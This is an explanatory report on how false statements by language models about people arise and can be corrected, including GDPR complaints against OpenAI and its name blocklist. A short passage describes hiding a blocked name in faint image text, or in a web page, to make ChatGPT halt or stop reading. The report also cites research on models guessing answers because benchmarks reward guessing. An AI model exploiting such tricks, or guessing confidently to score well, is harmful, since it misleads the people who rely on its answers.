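# Individual correction requests as a way to fix false model beliefs

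## False beliefs about people and where they can be corrected

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI and Google train these models on very large collections of text and offer them to the public as chatbots and search assistants. Some of the models' output about people is false. In a correction request, a person or organisation demands that a provider stop its model from producing a false claim about them and, where possible, make it produce the correct information instead.

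Suppose a customer asks a chatbot about Hanne Brekke, a fictional veterinarian in Bergen, and it falsely says that the authorities suspended her licence in 2016. A local newspaper had confused her with a colleague and printed a two-line correction the next day. Developers gather web text in bulk, so the training data includes the original article, perhaps in several copies, but may not include the correction, which is on a separate page. Even official corrections, which the EU and scientific journals publish in a structured form, are often missing from training data. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked up corrections to EU legislation in a public dataset for training legal models and found the erroneous wording still in place for 1,989 of 2,082 testable corrections (95.5%). A scientific dataset held about 12,200 retracted papers and didn't mention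 the retraction for 79% of them.

Training turns this text into weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's predictions. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes the weights as containing associations between a subject, a property and a value, such as "Brekke, licence status, suspended". They contain no file on Brekke that an engineer could open and edit. To test whether a model has learned an association, Staufer compares the probability it gives the true value with the probability it gives random alternatives, across many phrasings. In tests of 15 models on 200 people, memorisation increased with model size and with the person's presence on the web.

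Many products then add retrieval, which searches for documents when a customer asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from. If the search finds a page about some other Brekke, the model may treat the two women as one person. The last stage is the output filter, software outside the model that stops or alters an answer containing a listed name or detail. If an error passes the filter, the customer sees it in a single confidently worded sentence and can't tell from that sentence which stage introduced it.

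### What counts as a model belief

A model belief is a claim that a model asserts consistently across differently worded questions and uses in its reasoning, so a claim it makes only once doesn't count. The definition concerns behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness. The suspension is a model belief if the chatbot reports it under every phrasing and also leaves Brekke out when a farmer asks which vets in Bergen may prescribe antibiotics.

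Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use a similar standard. They trained a model on invented documents in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Then they gave it tasks that depended on the temperature but didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also argued with the model to see whether it would give up the claim. Belief in this sense comes in degrees. For example, a model trained to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied that law in physics problems, but could also identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

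Whether the word fits at all is something one can test. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they put 16 different requests to a model, some for a probability and some for a decision or a bet. They then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision the assumed relationship was

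logit P(yes) = a + b · logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The constants a and b depend on the request, and only z changes from case to case. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions put the answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), larger models also passed checks for consistent answers more often. These results are decent evidence that "belief" is a useful description of how strong models behave. But they come from judgements under uncertainty, which is a different task from recalling whether a named vet lost her licence. Finding out whether a model believes a particular false statement about a particular person still requires asking it.

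### Learned, guessed and assembled errors

A learned error is a false statement that the model took from its training data and holds in its weights. Gracia asked five models about passages of EU law with serious official corrections, without giving them any documents. All five answered that a safety test for plastics in contact with food was not mandatory, which matches the text as first published, but the corrected text makes the test mandatory. Over all 59 questions, the models gave the erroneous version in 45% of the answers that committed to either version. That is close to chance, and Gracia did not show that the answers came from the datasets examined. The three questions on which all five models repeated the old text are therefore the better candidates for learned errors.

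A guessed error is a false statement the model makes up because it never learned the fact, and it may change from one answer to the next. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* makes the same distinction between wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details and consistent errors that come from erroneous training data.

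Kalai and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how often guessing must happen. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where no pattern helps, a model fresh from its first round of training has, with at least 99% probability, an error rate of

error ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from actual frequencies. With a billion examples, the two middle terms come to about half a percentage point each, and δ is usually small at this stage. So if a fifth of the birthdays in the data occur only once, the model will get roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid the bound by answering "I don't know", but most of the benchmarks that developers compete on give no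 credit for this, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this keeps models guessing through later training. Errors about private individuals are especially likely because many facts about them appear on the web once or not at all.

An assembled error is a false statement a system produces by wrongly combining pages it has just retrieved. In January 2026 Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that accompanies search results, said two related Munich publishers were known for dubious business practices and linked them to companies with which they had no connection. LG München I (2026), the Munich regional court, found that none of the pages cited in the overview made that connection. The first source listed, a law firm's warning, did not refer to the publishers. The radio station CKOM reported that an AI Overview described the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a convicted sex offender, apparently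 confusing him with another man of the same surname. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) includes a case in which a system wrongly joined facts about two defendants. In another case, a system answered that a company had raised no money only because the retrieved text did not mention fundraising.

Each kind of error needs a different fix. Correcting a newspaper's web page today doesn't fix an error that an existing model has already learned. Someone has to change the model's weights or override what it learned by giving it a good source when it is asked the question. That source should be clearly marked. When Gracia showed models the original and corrected passages side by side, they chose the corrected one in 53% of cases. When each passage was dated and the correction was labelled as such, the four larger models chose it in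 99 to 100% of cases, though the labels made the task easy.

A guessed error involves no stored falsehood that could be removed. Blocking 15 June leaves 363 other wrong birthdays, so the repair is to supply the true date or train the model to respond that it has no date. With an assembled error, the weights and the pages may both be correct, and the system needs a way to distinguish the two companies. After the Munich publishers complained, Google's overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

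A single answer can mix these kinds. ChatGPT falsely told the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his children, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb reported in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that the accusation disappeared once ChatGPT began to search the web for people, but that the false data might still be in the model.

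### Four places for a correction

- Output filter. The provider lists Brekke's name, or her name together with the word "suspended", and the software stops or alters any answer that matches. The model underneath stays as it was, and in the case described in noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI said it could not block one wrong date without blocking everything about the man.
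- Retrieved sources. The provider makes the system look Brekke up before it answers, and the newspaper attaches its correction to the old article so that the search finds both. This can work within days, but only in products that search and only while the right page ranks high enough to be retrieved.
- Edited weights. Engineers change the trained model itself, either by knowledge editing, a small, targeted change meant to alter one fact, or by further training, which includes unlearning, meant to make the model behave as if it had never learned something. The correction then travels with every copy of the model, but so does any damage the change has done to neighbouring facts.
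- Training data for the next model. The developer deletes, replaces or flags the false article before training a successor. Nothing changes for people who use the present model, and training a new one for a single request is rarely possible, since the energy alone can cost several million dollars by the figure in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025).

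Regulators disagree about whether a person's right to correction covers the model itself or only its output. The data protection authority in Hamburg holds that the weights contain no personal data, so a person's rights apply to the output of the whole system. Théodore Christakis, a law professor writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, defends this approach, arguing that harm happens when someone reads an answer and that constant retraining would be technically difficult, sometimes inefficient and potentially costly. The French authority, the CNIL, goes further. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, it applies these rights to training datasets and to any model that is not anonymous, though it concedes that applying them to a model is much harder than applying them to a dataset.

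The Hamburg view suits guessed errors well, because the weights contain little to correct, but it is weaker for learned errors. Christakis deals only with cases where one company runs both the model and the product, but a filter inside ChatGPT does not protect Brekke when another firm builds its own service on the same model.

### Five tests for a correction

Suppose the provider tells Brekke that it has dealt with the matter. The first test is generality, which is how far the correction holds under other wordings, languages and questions that depend on the fact. The chatbot should describe her licence correctly in Norwegian as well as English, and it should put her back on the farmer's list. The second test is specificity, which is how far the correction leaves everything else unchanged, including facts about people with the same name. If another Hanne Brekke really did lose a licence, the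 chatbot should still provide that information.

Persistence is whether the correction survives later training, model updates and new model versions. A filter can survive a change of model if the provider keeps the list, while an edit to the old weights is lost when the provider trains a successor from scratch on the old article. Cost limits how many requests a provider can handle. It also matters legally, because CNIL's *AI and GDPR* accepts that cost or technical impossibility can sometimes justify a refusal.

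The fifth test is whether an outsider can check the result. Brekke sees only the model's answers. If the model still makes the false statement one time in ten, and she asks five times, she has a 59% chance of seeing five clean answers and concluding the problem is gone. Even after a long run of clean answers, she could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or only put a filter in front of it.

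### Three routes and one question

A person can demand a correction in three ways. The first is the right of rectification in EU data protection law, which lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected. Only human beings have this right, so the Munich publishers could not rely on it. The second is the company's own form. When the publishers complained by email, Google pointed them to its form. OpenAI has a form for removing personal data, and The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism* expected it to limit the damage without solving the problem. The third is a lawsuit. The publishers won an injunction backed by fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million and later ended the case, according to Turtle Island News' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*.

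All three routes start with one person and one statement. The simplest argument for relying on them is that the people affected already know the truth. Brekke knows without any research whether she ever lost her licence. She can probably produce a document, and she has more reason than anybody else to look up what chatbots tell her customers. A central fact-checker would have to investigate millions of people who appear in no reference work. Could requests from people who know the truth about themselves correct false model beliefs in large numbers without such a fact-checker?

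There are three reasons to doubt that individual correction requests will work well. People sometimes want the truth about themselves hidden, so somebody still has to do some fact-checking to judge the requests. People also have to notice the error, and MacIsaac learned of his only when a First Nation near Halifax confronted him with the summary and cancelled his concert. Finally, a provider that handles each request by hand may spend as much on the thousandth as on the first. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* describes the French authority's partial answer to this last problem. A developer can retrain periodically to satisfy many requests at once, and filter the output where retraining would be disproportionate. For those filters, the authority prefers general rules against producing personal data to lists of blocked names. Such rules would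 keep the false claim of a suspension from reaching the customer, but would not replace it with the fact that Brekke's licence is valid.

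## A wrong date of birth: the data protection complaints against ChatGPT

ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb. Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI refused, arguing that it could not correct the date or block only the date. He had also asked what data the company processed about him, but its reply did not disclose the data, their sources or their recipients. On 29 April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority, the DSB, on behalf of an unnamed "public figure". Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. noyb asked the authority to investigate how OpenAI keeps personal data accurate, order the company to answer the access request and bring its processing into line with the GDPR, and fine it.

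The dispute soon turned to which country should handle it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an EU base deals mainly with the authority in that country. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a dated log of the case, records that the DSB attempted conciliation in May 2024 and announced that it would send the complaint to Ireland if this failed. noyb asked it not to. In June OpenAI sent Schrems a fuller reply about his data, which noyb still considered incomplete. On 6 September the DSB concluded that it did not have sole jurisdiction, and in January 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) passed the complaint to its complaint-handling unit. The log has no later entry. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed the complaint as still pending two years and five months after filing. The GDPR gives a company one month to answer a request like Schrems's, or three in complex cases.

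### What three GDPR articles would require of a model

Article 5(1)(d) requires an organisation to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. This duty applies before anyone complains. For a chatbot, it would plausibly mean testing answers about people and training the model to admit when it doesn't know a date, as noyb said ChatGPT should have done.

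Article 16 contains the right of rectification, which lets a person have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. Applied to ChatGPT, it would mean that the chatbot gives Schrems's real birthday. He would have to tell OpenAI the date, and OpenAI would have to put it in the model's weights or in a source that the system retrieves.

Article 17 gives a right to erasure, but only on listed grounds, such as that the organisation processed the data unlawfully or no longer needs them. OpenAI would satisfy an erasure request if ChatGPT stopped giving a birthday for Schrems. Erasure suits errors that a model learned from a false article, because the developer can remove the article from the training data, but it does little to prevent guesses. If OpenAI deleted every page that states Schrems's true birthday, its next model would have even less information about the date.

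All three articles apply only to personal data, and it is not obvious that an invented statement counts. Meyerdierks and Jansen argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026) that this depends on whether the output appears fictional or factual. Under that test, a date of birth given in reply to a plain question would count because it appears factual.

OpenAI's other defence, that correction was impossible, met resistance early. In May 2024 a task force on ChatGPT reported to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where Europe's national authorities coordinate their work. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* quotes the report: "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance".

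### Why a model guesses birthdays

OpenAI has a partial excuse on statistical grounds. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues gives a lower bound on a model's error rate on arbitrary facts. The bound is s, the share of training examples whose fact occurs only once, minus corrections for the number of possible wrong answers (E), the number of training examples (N) and miscalibration (δ).

The theorem holds under fairly strict conditions. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, so knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. There is only one way to write each answer. The training text contains only true answers and "I don't know", and users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training text. Real data violate most of these conditions, but Kalai and colleagues expect false training text, varied phrasing and unfamiliar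 questions to add errors, so the lower bound on errors should still hold.

Facts that a model has read only once matter, even though it can remember them, because they indicate how many facts it has never read. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next item in a sample will be new as roughly the share of items seen exactly once so far. Suppose a tiny corpus contains ten statements of birthdays, four about one person, four about another, and one each about two more people. Two of the ten statements are about people mentioned only once, so the chance that the next question concerns somebody who isn't in the corpus is roughly one in five. A date picked at random for that person will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

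Now take a corpus of 100 million birthday statements, a fifth of which concern people who appear only once. Then s is 0.20, the correction 2/E is 2/364 or about 0.0055, and the correction (35 + 6 ln N)/√N is 145.5/10,000, or about 0.0146. A perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) therefore gets at least 18.0% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove a ceiling. Some efficient training method produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most

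s − s/(E + 1) + 13/√N,

which is 20.1% here, so the floor is nearly as high as it could be. In a smaller corpus it's much less informative. With a million statements it drops to 7.7%, and with a hundred thousand it is below zero and tells us nothing. An earlier version of the result, from 2024, had the opposite weakness. *Innovation* (2026) points out that its guarantee disappears once the corpus becomes too large relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it.

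The excuse is only partial because of δ. This is the difference between how often the model produces the answers it gives a probability above 1/E and how often those answers occur in the training text. A model that replies "I don't know" about everyone it hasn't read about makes no errors of this kind, but it abstains more often than the training text does, so its δ is about as large as s and the floor falls to zero. The first round of training works against such a model. Whenever δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of the answers above 1/E up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training tends to find such improvements. Later training doesn't push δ towards zero in this way. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

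Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, conclude that such errors are inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have just finished the first round of training. On the usual benchmarks, a randomly guessed birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the zero given for "I don't know". They propose telling the model in each question how confident it must be before it answers, and basing the penalty for wrong answers on that threshold. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so the same guess loses 0.99 points on average.

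None of this proves that ChatGPT was guessing about Schrems. The theorem concerns an average over many people, and he is well known enough that his birthday may occur often in the training data. noyb reports that the answers were repeatedly wrong but doesn't say whether ChatGPT gave the same wrong date each time, which would have suggested a learned error. If the answers were guesses, individual requests are a slow way to deal with them. In the example above, every 100 million questions produce some 18 to 20 million wrong birthdays, and a successful request corrects the answers about only one person. Training the model to abstain prevents nearly all of these errors without any requests, but it doesn't give anyone the correct date.

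### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who holds no public office and has never been accused of a crime, was the subject of a far worse invention than a wrong date of birth. Asked who he was, ChatGPT described two boys, aged 7 and 10, dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It said a court had convicted Holmen of murdering them and attempting to murder his third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. The story had his home town and number of sons right, and the age gap between the sons was close to the real one. Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a standard reply. noyb (2025) then filed a complaint for him with Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, on 20 March 2025.

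By then ChatGPT had started to search the web and no longer repeated the story. noyb wrote that the new version might make a repetition less likely, but noted that the old conversation still existed. It based the complaint on Article 5(1)(d) alone and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples) until it produces accurate results about Holmen. noyb also asked that OpenAI restrict its processing of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

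The request for fine-tuning assumes that something in the weights still needs correcting. That may be right, but the complaint contains only one answer to one question, which doesn't show that the model repeated the murder claim when the question was worded differently. The claim may therefore never have been a model belief as defined here. If ChatGPT made the story up on the spot, fine-tuning would have to either teach the model to decline questions about Holmen or give it more information about him, and the second option is awkward because he wants to remain private.

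noyb also tried to keep this case out of Ireland. It argued that the decisions about ChatGPT's model are made in the United States and that OpenAI's Dublin office, which opened in September 2023, was probably a formality. It had found only 22 employees there on LinkedIn, most of them in sales and customer support. The argument failed. According to noyb's page on the case, the DPC was the lead authority by 30 June 2025, and the complaint was still pending 20 months after filing.

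### Do the weights contain personal data?

Whether noyb can have the model itself changed depends on whether the weights contain personal data, which regulators dispute. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that they do not.

The argument starts with how models process text. Software cuts the text into tokens, fragments that are usually shorter than a word, and converts each into a number. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts billions of parameters that represent how the fragments relate to one another, for instance that "ller" is more likely than "he" to follow "Mü" in certain contexts. The model does not contain the full name. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each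 refers to a particular person or to something that person owns. A fragment such as "ller" does not refer to anyone, and in the commissioner's view the relationships between fragments don't either.

One objection is that models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data. The commissioner replied that a match can be a coincidence and that extracting such details usually takes a deliberate attack. Under the court's case law, information counts as personal only if somebody could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. An attack requires expertise and access to the training data to check the results, and it may be illegal in Germany. One research team put the cost of its attack at $200, but the commissioner objected that this covered only 25 million queries, not the researchers' time or comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

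The paper applies this reasoning to a case much like Schrems's, in which someone enters their own name into an organisation's chatbot and gets false information. The person can demand access, rectification and, where applicable, erasure for the system's inputs and outputs. In the commissioner's view the accuracy principle of Article 5(1)(d) doesn't apply to the model either.

Five months later, at the Irish authority's request, the Board gave its own view in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It found that information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and can still relate to them even when its encoding hides the connection. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both of extracting personal data about people in the training set and of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.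 Authorities must judge this case by case, using the developer's documentation. The Board also notes that output may be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically, but still calls such output personal data. IAPP counted 16 uses of "case by case" in the opinion and 161 of "may" or "might", and predicted that national authorities would take different approaches.

The Board's argument about storage is stronger than Hamburg's. Hamburg's point about fragments would also apply to a paper file, which can be full of personal data even though no single letter in it relates to anyone. Its stronger point is that a model composes each answer afresh and does not read out a record. This describes a guessed birthday well, but it is less convincing for facts that a model states correctly whenever anyone asks, such as Einstein's birthday. Details about a private person can also come out without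 an attack. ChatGPT got Holmen's home town and the number and sex of his children right in reply to one ordinary question. This may have been a coincidence, but all three details would have had to match by chance.

If Hamburg is right, OpenAI fulfils its duty to Holmen once ChatGPT's answers about him are accurate, whether through web search, an output filter or anything else. noyb would then have no legal basis for demanding fine-tuning. If the Board is right and the model isn't anonymous, the rights of rectification and erasure can extend to the weights. That would also affect other companies that use the same model. Article 19 requires an organisation to tell recipients of the data about a rectification or erasure, and the Board considers that this may be relevant when a developer passes a model on. Such a notice might help with errors in those companies' products, which a filter in ChatGPT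 doesn't affect.

Even so, the EDPB did not decide that a wrong date of birth entitles anyone to a retrained model. Its discussion of remedies covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. For those, an authority can go as far as ordering the erasure of the dataset or of the model itself. Impossibility doesn't excuse a breach, but the authority has to consider proportionality, including technical and financial feasibility, when it decides what to order.

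The opinion also outlines an optional safeguard that resembles a correction request. People could report that a model has memorised their data and explain how to reproduce the output, so that the developer can repeat the result and assess whether unlearning would help. This procedure would suit learned errors, but a guess that changes from one answer to the next might not reappear when the developer checks.

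### The Italian order and the annulled fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had already acted more forcefully. On 30 March 2023, after press reports of a data breach at ChatGPT, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met several conditions. According to a Garante press release, OpenAI had to provide tools for people to request rectification of inaccurate data that the service had generated about them, or erasure if rectification was technically impossible. The tools had to be open to people who had never used ChatGPT. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set a deadline of 30 April for the first seven conditions. Under threat of losing a national market, OpenAI introduced its form for removing personal data within weeks. The Garante did not specify how a correction should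 work inside the model, and by allowing erasure instead, it accepted that rectification might fail.

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The violations it listed were failing to report the data breach, training models without first identifying a legal basis, giving people too little information, having no system to check users' ages, and not carrying out an earlier information campaign. Inaccurate output was not among them, so even if the fine had been upheld, it would not have settled whether a false statement about a person breaches Article 5(1)(d).

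On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Rome court, annulled the decision because the Garante had lacked jurisdiction. The Garante had opened its penalty proceedings on 26 January 2024, before the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin company as its EU establishment on 15 February. The court held that from that day the case belonged in Ireland, even though it had begun lawfully in Rome. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the EDPB, under which a pending case moves to the country of the company's new establishment if no authority has yet made a final decision. The Garante had argued that this rule covers only continuing violations and that it could still punish completed ones, but the court found no legal basis for the distinction. As PPC Land reports, citing Christakis and the legal scholar Giulio Monga, the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.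 The Garante has temporarily removed the decision from its website, according to a notice at Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

OpenAI's appeal concerned the fine and the new campaign, so the court did not rule on the 2023 demand for a correction tool. But the judgment leaves very little case law for anyone requesting a correction. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Italian decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe. The DPC now has Schrems's and Holmen's complaints, as well as the file on continuing violations that the Garante sent it earlier. Whether the right of rectification covers a model's weights will probably depend on what the DPC decides, in cooperation with the other authorities concerned.

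### An older complaint and a proposed amendment

Poland's data protection authority, the UODO, received a similar complaint before noyb filed either of its complaints. Lukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, asked ChatGPT for his biography in March 2023 and found errors. He asked OpenAI to correct them and to tell him what data it processed about him. Unsatisfied with the replies, he complained to the UODO in August, and it announced an investigation the following month. If the Italian decision was the only final enforcement action in March 2026, Olejnik's complaint had not led to one after two and a half years.

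The law may change before any of these cases ends. In its Digital Omnibus package, the European Commission has proposed a new GDPR article on the use of personal data for AI, numbered 88c in its draft and 88bis in the version before the member states. noyb's *AI: EU Member States plan "digital expropriation" of Europeans*, published on 21 September 2026, describes a leaked compromise text from the Irish presidency of the Council. By noyb's account, companies that train or use AI would automatically have a legitimate interest in using personal data, including old data and data about people who were never their customers. noyb is campaigning against the proposal, and the text was still under negotiation. The provision it describes covers whether a company may use the data, not whether its statements are accurate, so Schrems could still invoke Article 16 over his birthday. Erasure would be harder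 to obtain, because people could seldom argue that a developer had used their data unlawfully.

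## How OpenAI handles correction requests: blocked names, blocked details and web search

OpenAI faced objections from individuals well before noyb filed its first complaint. In early 2023, members of the public told Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, that ChatGPT named him among the people found guilty in a bribery case. The case was real, and Hood had worked for the company involved, Note Printing Australia, which is owned by the country's central bank. But his lawyers said he had reported the bribes (Fortune, 2023), and nobody had charged him with a crime. Hood gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error or face a defamation suit. In April the company agreed to filter out the false statements, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). By mid-2023, ChatGPT was breaking off conversations in which his name came up.

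Few people noticed until late November 2024, when users found that the name "David Mayer" had the same effect. They searched for other such names and found Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, had a complaint similar to Hood's. ChatGPT had generated a false story that he was accused of sexual harassment over a 2018 trip to Alaska with students, while he was teaching at Georgetown. No one had made such an accusation, the trip never happened, he has never taught at Georgetown, and the *Washington Post* article that ChatGPT cited did not exist. He wrote about the story but did not sue. Turley recalls in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that OpenAI never contacted him and that for more than a year people who looked him up in ChatGPT got an error message.

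According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, Scorza, an Italian data protection lawyer, had explained on Twitter how to use the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data about him deleted. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had neither threatened to sue nor asked for a block. Nobody seems to know why Faber, a presenter on the business channel CNBC, was on the list. The blocking of names continued into 2025. In *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies*, Rall writes that ChatGPT stopped responding to questions about him after he published an article headed "ChatGPT Libeled Me. Can I Sue?"

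OpenAI has not explained the list. Ars Technica concluded from the timing that the company introduced the filter for Hood and then used it to keep ChatGPT from inventing things about other people. Techdirt called this speculation. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who studies the ethics of technology, was quoted in Deccan Herald as also saying that legal risk was a possible reason. The explanation fits Hood, Turley and Rall, who had all complained in public about false statements, but it doesn't fit Zittrain. ChatGPT also still answered questions about Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation, so a lawsuit did not guarantee a place on the list.

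The name David Mayer may have been blocked by accident. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that a tool had flagged the name by mistake, and then lifted the block. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) discusses two men who might explain the block. One was a historian, by then dead, whom official agencies had confused with a Chechen terrorist using the same name. The other, a member of the Rothschild banking family, said he had made no request.

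### How a name filter works

A name filter is much simpler than a language model. It checks what the user types and what the model produces against a list of character strings. If it finds a match, it stops the answer and displays an error message. ChatGPT shows its answers as it generates them, so users saw half a reply about David Mayer appear and then vanish.

404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports a test that shows the filter checks ChatGPT's output. Users asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The blocked name was not in the prompt but would have been in the answer, and ChatGPT stopped with the usual error.

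Blocking a name works well for keeping a false claim away from it. The block covers every question whose answer would include the name and costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can check it by typing the name. It also lasts across model releases. Hood's name stopped ChatGPT in mid-2023 and still did in December 2024, although OpenAI had released new models in the meantime.

The filter fails the specificity test because it matches a string of letters rather than a person. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not use ChatGPT to sort the class list. The filter also blocks all true information about the person who complained. Hood had wanted people to know that he exposed the bribery, but after the block ChatGPT could no longer tell them that. Turley asks whether people need a right to be known alongside the right to be forgotten, and notes that American law has no established precedent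 for one.

A block can produce new errors. When Rall asked ChatGPT who had won a certain prize or written one of his books, it either refused to answer or gave a false answer. A user who asks who wrote a book has no reason to suspect that a filter affected the response.

The filter covered only OpenAI's own chatbot. Ars Technica found, and Willison (2024) also noted, that developers got normal answers about all the blocked people through the API, which lets them build other products on the models. So OpenAI had not put the block in the models' weights, and other companies' products could still include what the models had produced about Turley. Microsoft's Bing, which ran on GPT-4, had already repeated the harassment story.

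Strangers can also misuse a list of blocked names. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user would not have known why. A website owner could likewise add a blocked name to a page to prevent ChatGPT from reading it.

Techdirt argues that hard-coding names is neither sustainable nor scalable. This is doubtful in computing terms, since software can check a text against a million names in a fraction of a second. But each blocked name also affects other people who share it. If OpenAI blocked 100,000 names and each belonged to 20 other people, ChatGPT would be unable to name two million people who had not asked to be blocked.

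### From the form to the blocklist

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's procedure comes from a joint investigation that Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta opened in May 2023. The regulators questioned OpenAI in writing, interviewed employees in San Francisco and tested ChatGPT in a laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published the findings as *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* on 6 May 2026. They concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired, but the regulators also considered newer measures that the company described to them.

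Brekke, the vet with the invented suspension, wouldn't need a ChatGPT account to ask OpenAI to act. She would select "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses" on the company's Privacy Portal. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, she would have to supply proof of identity such as a government ID, the details that appear in the answers, links to the chats, and precise reasons why the information is wrong. The form is for removal, but the company's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, also mentions correction and directs both kinds of request to the same portal.

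The chat links are hard to get for anyone who, like Hood, hears of the false claim from other people. Brekke would have to ask her customer for the link or get ChatGPT to repeat the claim.

OpenAI first tries to verify that the information relates to Brekke. If it can, it checks whether the model produces the claim. This check can easily miss a guess. If the claim appears in one answer out of ten, a reviewer has to ask 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The regulators don't report how many times OpenAI's reviewers ask.

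The company then considers, among other things, whether the person has a public or professional role, how old and sensitive the information is, whether it comes from an official source, and whether the public has an interest in it. Several of these factors count against Brekke. A vet's licence is part of her professional life, and customers have good reason to ask about it, so OpenAI might well keep a true report of a suspension. Her request therefore depends on proving the report false.

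OpenAI judges accuracy from the evidence that comes with the request and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". Individual requests were supposed to make such fact-checking unnecessary, but OpenAI has left most of it to the person who complains. Brekke can send a letter from the licensing authority, but someone accused of an affair or of cheating in an exam may have no document to send. Requiring evidence also gives some protection against people who want to hide the truth, since an assertion alone should not be enough, though a forged letter might pass.

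If OpenAI accepts that the claim is false, it may try to fine-tune the model to correct it. The regulators' account contains no example of a correction made this way. If OpenAI can't correct the claim this way, it adds Brekke's verified personal information, such as her name, to a blocklist. Filters then stop ChatGPT from answering questions that include this information and from displaying it in answers. More than three years after Hood's ultimatum, OpenAI still described to the regulators the same fallback that had removed him from ChatGPT's answers.

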